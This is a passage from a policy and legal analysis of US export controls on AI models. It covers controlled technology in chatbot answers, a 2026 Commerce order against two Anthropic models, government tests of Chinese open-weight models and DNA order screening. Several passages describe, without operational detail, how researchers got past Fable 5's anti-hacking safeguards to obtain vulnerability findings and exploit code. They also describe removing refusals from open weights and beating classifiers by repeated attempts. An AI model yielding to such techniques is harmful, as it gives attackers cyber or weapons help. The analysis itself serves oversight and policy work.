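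The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item. Because a foreign user receives the model's answer, the article concludes that the exporter is most plausibly the company that runs the model. Civil liability under export law is strict, so the company could be responsible even if a user had tricked the model. Stewart had raised the same possibility in 2024. BIS's old advice that computing services are not exports seems a weak defense for the company, because that advice was based on the provider sending no technology to the customer, and a chatbot's answer may contain technology.

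Compliance would be extremely difficult. An expert can take hours to classify one piece of information, and the result also depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can falsify. As a hypothetical example, suppose a service gives 100 million answers a day and one in 100,000 needs two hours of review. The company would need 250 specialists working eight hours a day. Blocking every technical field on the control lists would be cheaper but would ruin the product for ordinary engineers and students.

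The article therefore recommends that the agencies issue guidance that is strict for the most sensitive technology and more flexible elsewhere. This is sensible for nonproliferation because information about CBRN weapons is a small part of what the two sets of regulations cover, and developers already filter for much of it.

The same law can also obstruct model testing. The ITAR require government authorization for almost any transfer of controlled technical data to a foreign person, and the few exemptions generally do not apply to biological agents, according to a Lawfare analysis of biological evaluations. A company may therefore need permission before asking a foreign virologist to judge a model's most dangerous answers. An article in Just Security suggests that AI companies adopt technology control plans, which universities and defense firms already use. These plans include logs, staff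 screening and limits on who can see what.

### Published information and three sample answers

The most important limit on this argument is the exclusion for published information. The EAR do not cover published technology, which is technology the public can get without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library, a journal, an open conference or a public website. The ITAR have a narrower exclusion that depends on specific channels, so a fact on an obscure website might fall outside the EAR but not the ITAR.

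Consider three answers from the same chatbot.

In the first, a user asks for the equation that relates a rocket's thrust to its exhaust speed. Just Security is right that answering one person does not count as publication. But the equation was already public in any textbook on the subject, and rewording it does not make it secret, so the company needs no license.

In the second, a user asks how to make a controlled heat-resistant material for missile parts, and the model combines details from patents, theses and equipment manuals. Just Security argues that the combination can be new controlled information even if every detail in it was public. This is convincing where the model fills a gap. If public sources give eight of a process's ten steps and the model supplies the other two, those two are unpublished and may be the ones that matter. The argument is less convincing where all ten steps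 are public and the model only puts them in order, since that does not obviously create new technology. But choosing the one method that works from a hundred published variants takes expertise, and that choice may not appear in any source. The regulations do not clearly resolve this case, and neither agency has issued authoritative guidance on it.

The government made a similar argument about combined public facts in the 1979 *Progressive* case. It relied on the Atomic Energy Act, so the case does not settle what "published" means in the EAR.

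In the third case, the model proposes a new design for a pump that matches an entry on the control list. No source contains the design, so the exclusion does not apply, and sending it without a license to a user in a country for which one is required would be an export violation. This case best supports Just Security's view, if the design works. If the pump would fail, it is doubtful that anyone "needs" the information to produce a controlled item. A company would have to test the design to know whether it works, and it cannot do this for every answer.

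These cases also show how far the legal test differs from uplift. The EAR would not restrict a model's help with published methods, even if a novice gained a great deal from it, but an unpublished detail could need a license even if it helped an expert only a little. Even a large uplift would not prove that a model had released controlled technology, because information that is hard to find can still count as published.

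### Weapons end uses and nuclear technology

The end-use controls in the EAR apply to both listed and unlisted items if the exporter knows that the recipient will use them for certain nuclear activities, for missiles in specified countries, or for chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of such use, so a company cannot protect itself by deliberately ignoring warning signs. The controls do not apply to published information, because the EAR do not cover it.

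A separate provision forbids Americans to support such weapons programs without a license, even if their help involves no item subject to the EAR. A developer that knew a customer was working on a nerve agent and kept the account open could therefore violate the provision, even if its model gave the customer only textbook information.

Both provisions depend more on what the developer knows about the customer than on what the model can do. Testing a model cannot show that a particular user is building a weapon, but monitoring users might. This gives companies a reason not to monitor, because a company that watches its users closely acquires knowledge that a careless competitor lacks. BIS could reduce this problem by being more lenient with companies that monitor and report, as export agencies often are with firms that disclose their own violations.

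Under separate regulations known as Part 810, the Energy Department controls American help to foreign civilian nuclear programs, including unclassified technology for reactors, enrichment and reprocessing. It gives general permission for much of this help to listed countries. For other countries, and for the most sensitive technology anywhere, a company needs specific approval from the Secretary of Energy. Part 810 also exempts public information. It does not cover secret weapons design, which the law on Restricted Data protects.

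The NNSA tests models against classified knowledge and also runs the Part 810 system. If its testers found that a model could give unpublished help with enrichment, they could take the finding to the officials in their own agency who decide on nuclear exports. Those officials would still need a way to apply the finding to a public chatbot, because Part 810 is written for companies that know which country they are helping.

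### Where a capability finding could count

The rules differ in what triggers them, and this determines whether a test of a model's abilities could affect the outcome.

| Rule | Trigger | Use of a capability finding |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 4E091 for weights (repealed) | More than 10²⁶ training operations; closed weights | None for deciding whether a license was needed; possible in deciding whether to grant it |
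| 2026 chip rule | Computing power, destination and company headquarters | None for deciding whether a license is needed |
| Controls on technology in answers | Content of the answer; recipient's nationality and location | Limited: shows which subjects a developer should watch |
| Exclusion for published information | Whether the public can already get the information | None |
| Weapons end-use controls | What the exporter knows about the use | Indirect: makes a warning sign about a user more serious |
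| Is-informed letter | Commerce's judgment that a transfer is too risky | Direct: the finding can be the reason for the letter |
| Part 810 | Type of nuclear technology and destination | Direct, where the Secretary must approve the transfer |

Both rules that can use a finding directly leave the decision to an official. This makes them flexible, but a company cannot predict the result, and outsiders may never learn what evidence the official relied on. Commerce relied on this kind of discretion in its June 2026 order against two Anthropic models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the department's claim of authority over a model itself as novel.

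Tests of foreign models could matter too, because the EAR let BIS remove or relax a control when buyers can get a comparable item from another country. If CAISI found that a Chinese open-weight model helped as much with chemical weapons as a closed American one, a license requirement for the American model would do little to prevent proliferation, though BIS might keep it for other reasons.

A better entry for weights would require developers to submit a model for testing if it was trained with enough compute or on specialized biological data. Whether exporting the weights required a license would then depend on the test result. Developers would know early that a test was coming, and a large but harmless model would not need a license. BIS would have to publish, at least in broad terms, the result that triggers the license requirement, and update it as testing improves. It would also need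 an evaluator that could finish testing before a planned export, which would be hard for a center with $10 million a year.

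## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department was not enforcing any control on model weights in June 2026, but it could still impose a license requirement on a single company by letter. On June 12, Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic one of these "is-informed" letters, requiring a license before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide that night, and Lutnick withdrew the order 18 days later.

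Commerce reportedly issued the order because of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. No public account links the order to CBRN weapons. The case matters for weapons controls because Commerce could send the same kind of letter about a model that helps people build such weapons. Much the same legal disputes would follow, and officials would again have to decide how much evidence they need before taking a product away from its users.

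### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for use in defensive cybersecurity.

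Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the concern to the White House. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's version of what happened next, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

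Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, but he gave no specific facts to support this. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it also cut off Americans, whom the order did not cover.

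Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for the organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

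Lutnick's final letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke these commitments.

### The legal grounds

Commerce regularly uses is-informed letters to stop semiconductors and chipmaking equipment from going to particular customers in China that may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. It does not publish the letters, and they often come before a broader public restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner who might use the two models, rather than a few suspect buyers.

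Mayer Brown reports that he cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. The order is lawful only if the export rules cover the models, letting a foreigner use them counts as an export, and the stated risk justifies a worldwide ban.

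Export law defines technology by the item it helps someone develop, produce or use, but Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 is necessary. The EAR's definition does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before companies sold access to chatbots.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things that Commerce might have meant to control.

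| Possible target | What reaches a foreign customer | Whom a control would affect | Fit with existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing; they stay on the developer's servers | Mainly foreign employees who handle them | Strongest |
| Particular answers | The text of the answer | Users who receive technology for a controlled item | Plausible, but depends on the answer |
| Any use of the model | Only the answers | Every foreign user | Weakest |

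An export control on model weights was the easiest option to defend but the least useful. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could have barred some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

Rozenshtein thought the order plausible on June 15, when the letter was still secret. Bloomberg published the letter the next day. Its text made the order harder to defend because Lutnick had imposed the requirement on the two models themselves without specifying any dangerous category of answers.

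### Whether remote use is an export

The dispute over remote use matters most because that is how most people use closed models. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that giving customers remote access to software is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter. An agency can change its position, but courts generally expect it to explain why, and Commerce published no explanation.

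The rules on deemed exports support the same conclusion. In 2016 BIS explained that a "release" has to reveal the technology, so a brief look at an item or a theoretical chance of access may not be enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this to Anthropic's customers, who send a prompt and receive text but never see the weights, the architecture or the source code.

Commerce's best reply would be that users can copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay answers by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs. A skilled programmer can sometimes do this, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

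The comparison is persuasive, and distillation is a poor reason for so broad an order. Copying a model this way takes far more questions than a normal customer asks, so Commerce could have required limits on heavy use. Amazon also had not reported any copying.

The essay also suggests, less convincingly, that Fable 5 might fall outside the EAR altogether because they exclude widely disseminated software. But if customers never receive the model, Anthropic has disseminated only its answers. The company can't easily argue both that it kept the model on its servers and that it gave the model to the public.

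The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported, passed the House in January 2026 but had not become law by November. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS currently lacks this power. This supports the critics somewhat, though legislators also pass bills to confirm powers that an agency already has.

Sanctions law is not clearly a better basis. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services for Russia, but it protects "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers, and it has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

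### A worldwide ban for a risk from a few countries

Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users from listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about such users. But the firm knows of no precedent for using this provision to require a license for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose.

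The government could answer that a ban limited to the listed countries could be evaded, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a front company in Canada. This is a good reason to require identity checks, but not to cut off every Canadian. Spies can use almost any online service through a third country, so the same argument would justify cutting Canadians off from almost all of them.

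An order based on weapons risk could avoid some of these problems. A worldwide scope would fit better with the end-use controls for chemical and biological weapons. The ban on supporting such weapons programs does not depend on an export, so the argument about remote access would matter less. Commerce would still have to connect the model to a weapons use. If it knew of one suspicious laboratory, it could order the developer to close that laboratory's account. To cut off all foreign users, it would need evidence that the danger came from the model's general availability.

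### The lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order, but one of its customers sued the US government. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. It filed its complaint in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). It argues that Commerce exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

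Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, and no ruling appears to have followed. The government can now argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion can reply that Lutnick reserved the right to impose the requirement again. If the court accepts the government's argument, the next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

### What assessment lay behind the order

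Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI (since renamed CAISSI).

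Kessler said in general terms that the government assesses frontier models independently, but did not describe any particular test. That statement leaves open whether CAISI examined Amazon's technique before June 12 or Lutnick relied mainly on Amazon's report.

He also said that the order had gone through no interagency review and needed none. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their approval. This explains why the order needed no review under section 744.22, but it is less convincing for section 4817, which has its own requirements for interagency consultation and public notice. Four House members, two from each party, had asked Lutnick on June 18 whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, why it could skip it.

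Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), has 12 questions and is a good guide to what Commerce should have disclosed. They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the bodies that took part. They also asked whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade Commerce to lift the requirement. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting, so secrecy was no reason to refuse. Commerce does not appear to have published a reply.

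Anthropic has said much more, though it had an obvious interest in minimizing the problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It later repeated the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration. Those eight included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an order to Anthropic could not restrict.

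If Anthropic's comparison is right, the technique gave a hacker almost no uplift, even if the code looked alarming on its own. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. But Anthropic tested only what Amazon had got out of the model. The comparison does not rule out that a person who gets past a filter on one task might get past it on a more dangerous one.

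Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Even with a high block rate, repeated attempts can succeed, whether the user is seeking help with weapons or hacking. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice, a developer can notice a user whose requests keep triggering the classifier, and Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

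Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own evaluators thought well of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had led to the order. CAISI has not published the results, so outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's account.

A senior administration official also blamed Anthropic's conduct, saying the company's "recklessness" in responding to the warning had led to the controls, as Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A developer that ignores a credible warning is a greater risk than one that acts on it, so its response is relevant, but it is not evidence of what the model can do. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated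 the June order. Commerce could have answered suspicions of a grudge by publishing how it compared Fable 5 with other companies' models.

### Speed and secrecy against published criteria

The government's strongest argument is that ordinary rulemaking is too slow. Fable 5 was already available to hundreds of millions of people. If someone had found a reliable way to make it produce cyber weapons or instructions for a pathogen, a public comment period would have given attackers months to use that method. Publishing the evidence could also have taught them the technique. A letter takes effect at once, and Commerce can withdraw it as quickly if the danger proves smaller than it feared. The pressure also produced a better classifier and closer cooperation within three weeks.

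The order was very imprecise, but it was easy to enforce. Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, and Anthropic turned the model off within hours. R Street, a Washington think tank, objects that export controls can only work where there are physical chokepoints, such as a port or a shipment with serial numbers. This is a fair objection to controls on software that people download, but it doesn't describe Fable 5 well.

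The critics have a stronger case on procedure. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's final letter set no criteria for imposing the requirement again and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law. It also argues that if a single narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also thinks a jailbreak-proof model is unattainable at present.

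These positions are easier to reconcile than they appear. Commerce could publish its criteria while keeping the details of a technique secret. An emergency order could take effect immediately but lapse after, say, 14 days unless Commerce gave the company written findings and a reviewer with a security clearance confirmed them. The company could appeal in a closed hearing. Officials could still act as quickly as they do now, but they would have to show someone their evidence soon afterwards.

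Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have started drafting criteria for rating jailbreaks. They propose to score how much ability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it enables, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first two, by Anthropic's account.

The scale would need changes before anyone used it to assess weapons risks. Treating a narrow jailbreak as less serious makes sense for hacking, because a hacker who can perform only one task is usually limited. But a weapons program may need help with only one step because its staff can already do the rest. A narrow jailbreak that supplied that step could be more dangerous than a broad one that revealed only textbook chemistry.

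### Allied users

The order made no exception for allies, although the 2025 rule on weights had made one for companies from allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that companies and government users in friendly countries lost the models without warning or any contractual remedy. Some had been using them to find weaknesses in their own networks, and Axios reports that the shutdown set back allies' cyber defenses.

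Foreign users also waited longer to regain access. On June 26, American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure were the first to get Mythos 5 back. When Lutnick withdrew the controls four days later, Anthropic was still consulting the government about restoring access for its international Glasswing partners.

The order could also have interfered with safety testing. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but because the institute is foreign, the letter's terms would have required a license before it could use the model again. For a CBRN risk, shutting it out would be a serious mistake, because it is one of the few organizations able to check Commerce's findings. A standing exemption for allied government evaluators would prevent this.

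Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to the best models is now a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers, pool resources with neighbors and keep open-weight models in reserve. They admit that the danger is mostly in the future, since most successful intrusions still result from basic security failings.

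Their advice is sensible for the countries concerned but complicates nonproliferation. A government that moves its laboratories to an open-weight model no longer risks losing access through a US order. It also gives up the developer's monitoring and any chance of a recall if a later test finds that the model helps with weapons. Each sudden cutoff of a closed model makes future controls a little less effective, because more users will have an alternative ready.

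### What Commerce has done since

The government soon applied similar pressure to OpenAI without a public order. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The company called this a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process.

Officials have based that process on Executive Order 14409 and its voluntary tests for hacking abilities. Kessler made the tests sound less voluntary when he told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the order's procedure. A developer that has watched Anthropic lose its main product for 18 days has good reason to cooperate, regardless of what the executive order says about permits.

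The White House had still not published the resulting framework by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which calls the result a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

BIS's November rule on chips adds a new provision for is-informed letters but does not settle whether using a model is an export. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, BIS also holds that its 2023 rules already restricted renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, although the rules did not expressly say so. As with Anthropic, the agency relied on older wording for a broad power without waiting for Congress. Its case is stronger for chips, because the hardware crosses a border before anyone rents it.

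No general rule on access to models appears to have followed. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items that do not yet have their own entry. BIS would first have to identify the technical features that make a model a concern, and every developer could then check its products against them.

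## Open-weight models: what assessment can do after release

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because its customers never had the weights. Four days after Lutnick's letter, the Beijing company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, so anyone with enough computing power could download and run the model. Evaluators can test an open-weight model more easily than a closed one, but they have no obvious remedy if the result is bad.

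### The American tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 8, 2026) judges that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers.

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions. Automated graders recorded how often it fully complied and how much relevant detail it gave. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models it was compared with, though less often than the other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so CAISI considered it moderately robust against them.

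CAISI tested the American models with their classifiers on, as the public uses them, and GLM-5.2 without any, as in a downloaded copy. The comparison fairly shows what each model gives an ordinary user, but not how much of the gap comes from Z.ai's training and how much from the missing classifiers. CAISI also did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measured willingness to answer rather than uplift.

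CAISI warns that anyone who runs the model can remove its refusals, and that the test results are therefore only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. CAISI had the weights and could have altered them to estimate an upper bound, but it tested no version with the refusals removed.

### Kimi K3 and the gaps in the public record

Two weeks later CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from another Beijing company, Moonshot AI. The assessment measured only the model's hacking ability (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The agencies published nothing on its biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear abilities. An earlier CAISI evaluation,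 of Kimi K2 Thinking, covered hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics.

The agencies published their assessment on July 23, before the weights were out. Moonshot had opened Kimi K3 to users as a service on July 16 and planned to release the weights by July 27. It later released them under a custom license, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Neither agency had the power to stop a Chinese company from releasing the weights, whatever the tests found.

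The broadest public comparison of models' refusals to answer biology questions comes from SecureBio, an American nonprofit that works on biological threats. Its paper *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 prompts written by 15 specialists. Of these, 249 concern the most dangerous knowledge, which a model should withhold from everyone, and 149 concern dual-use research, which it should discuss only with verified researchers. The other 144 are harmless.

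SecureBio ran the prompts on 52 models. Refusal rates on the dangerous and dual-use prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and no open-weight model refused even half of them. Nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless prompts, so refusing less made the open models little more useful for ordinary biology.

Some developers publish their own ratings. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the company's first open-weight model, released in November, as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control.

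| Assessment | Biology | Chemistry | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Refusals and level of detail | No weapons test | No weapons test |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | None | None | None |
| SecureBio on 52 models | Refusals | Planned | Planned |
| Reflection AI on Beam | Developer's rating | Developer's rating | No rating |

No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using an open-weight model, or a government test of such a model against classified nuclear knowledge. The NNSA could run GLM-5.2 on a classified computer without Z.ai's permission, and it may have done so without publishing the result.

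### Why nobody can recall the weights

Suppose CAISI found that GLM-5.2 gives a trained chemist serious help with a nerve agent. Z.ai could take the model off its download page, but everyone who already had a copy would keep it and could post it again. Nobody has a full list of those people. Z.ai could also train a safer version, but users could keep running the old one. A license might give the company grounds to sue someone who misused the model, but that person would still have it.

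The developer of a closed model can respond much more effectively. While SecureBio was finishing its benchmark, Google added refusals to the service through which people use Gemini 3.1 Pro. Refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30%, and the model still answered harmless ones.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is computing power. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte each, the parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold, so most users will rent access from a hosting company. That company can add a classifier, keep logs and close accounts, and a government could warn it as soon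 as an assessment produced a bad result. These measures would hinder novices more than a state program with its own hardware, and they will matter less as smaller models improve.

### How much time a control on a closed model buys

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It combined scores from many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it measured the time back to the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. When Epoch required the open model to score higher than the closed one, the lag grew to six months.

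If the lag is L months and a government restricts a closed model d months after its release, the restriction buys at most

B = L − d

months before people can download something about as capable. With a four-month lag, a control that starts at release buys four months, and one that starts two months later buys two. The results of the biology trial came out six months after its last session, so a government that waited for such evidence would have gained no time at all. Epoch's scores are consistent with this. Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot released in January 2026, scored slightly above OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the leading models when the trial began.

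The true lag may be longer. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would make it nearly eight months. A control could also lengthen the lag by cutting off any open developers who rely on distillation.

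A few months would be enough to warn hosting companies and update the software that checks DNA orders, but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

The general lag may also be wrong for biology. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, so the lag varies by field. CAISI's results suggest the gap is smaller in science than in hacking. On olympiad-level science problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, against 79.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, differences within the margin of error. On a test of writing software exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. The science results do not support assuming a long lag in biology, although the problems do not measure weapons knowledge.

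The comparison also depends on safeguards. Refusals and classifiers make it hard for a person who wants help with a pathogen to get everything a closed model could provide. An open model with its refusals removed has no such barriers, so it could be more useful to that person even if it is four months behind. In that case, a control on the closed model would not delay them.

The lag also matters more if better models can overcome what stopped the novices. SecureBio and RAND later analyzed transcripts from the biology trial and found that the chatbots often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. So lack of practice was probably not the only obstacle. More accurate models could help novices more, and open models would offer the same improvement some months later.

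SecureBio now publishes an index of biology capabilities that uses Epoch's method, so researchers could calculate a separate lag for biology. That lag would be a better guide for weapons policy than the general figure.

### Testing altered versions before release

The best time to test an open-weight model is before release, when the developer can still withhold the weights. Evaluators should test both the model itself and what a determined user could turn it into. For the second test, they remove the model's refusals, train it further on the relevant science and let it use search tools, then measure how much it helps.

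Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology. That version still fell short of the closed model o3, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The reliability of such a test depends on how much effort the developer puts into it. Users will have years to work on the weights and may develop better methods, so a developer should leave a wide margin below its threshold.

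Under Reflection's framework, "Limited" means that a model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or materially expand the threats, relative to comparable open-weight models. This comparison is sensible for a single release, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally useful one is already openly available.

However, the rule does not limit how much a user's chance of success can rise over many releases. Suppose each new model makes a user 10% more likely to succeed than the last one did, and every developer considers 10% immaterial. After ten releases the chance is 2.6 times what it was (1.1¹⁰), and no developer has broken the rule. Developers should therefore also set a fixed ceiling on the total increase, measured against what people could do without any of these models.

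### Leaving dangerous data out

Refusals only keep a model from giving an answer it could produce. If the developer leaves the dangerous material out of the training data, the model may not be able to produce the answer even after somebody removes the refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data for small language models. They found that the models resisted substantial further training on the subject, with no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied with the question.

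The evidence for specialized biological models is less encouraging. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases, and that models might already have learned dual-use information from the permitted data. The research institute GovAI warns in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI agents can help users undo such safeguards. Data exclusion therefore delays misuse more reliably than it prevents it. It also hinders science, because people who develop vaccines need models with knowledge of dangerous viruses.

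Developers don't always go this far. Reflection removed duplicates, unnecessary personal data and "not safe for work" content from Beam's training data, but it put off filtering for specific harms until future models.

### Restricted access to biological tools

A developer of biological design tools can keep the weights private and offer the tool through a website, where it can check users and watch for suspicious designs. The risks are growing as the tools improve. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used the models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to compose whole viral genomes, and 16 of the designs produced working viruses that kill bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses do not infect people, but RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) treats the experiment as a warning of what AI might make possible.

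NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that a growing number of companies already sell design services this way. NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear and biological threats, adds that restricting access makes it harder for outsiders to see what a model can do, which complicates decisions about how to govern it. Developers could reduce this problem by giving government evaluators the weights under a confidentiality agreement.

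Somebody also has to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. Requiring a university address would be easy to enforce but would exclude small companies and many scientists in poorer countries. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab could test better ways to decide who gets access. It has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind plans to offer trusted access to its Gemini and specialized science models. However, restricting a tool offers little protection if anyone can download a comparable one for free.

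### How DNA companies check orders

DNA synthesis screening applies at the point where a digital design becomes physical material. It works the same way regardless of which model a person used or how they altered the model.

Most laboratories that need a long piece of DNA order it from a company. They send the sequence as a file, and the company builds the DNA and ships it. A company that screens its orders does four things first:

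1. Software compares the sequence, and the protein it would produce, with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. If the sequence looks dangerous, a specialist examines the order, since many matches are harmless.
3. Staff check who the customer is, where they work and why they need the DNA.
4. The company fills the order, asks for more evidence or refuses, and may report the customer to the authorities.

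Many large companies do this voluntarily as members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group.

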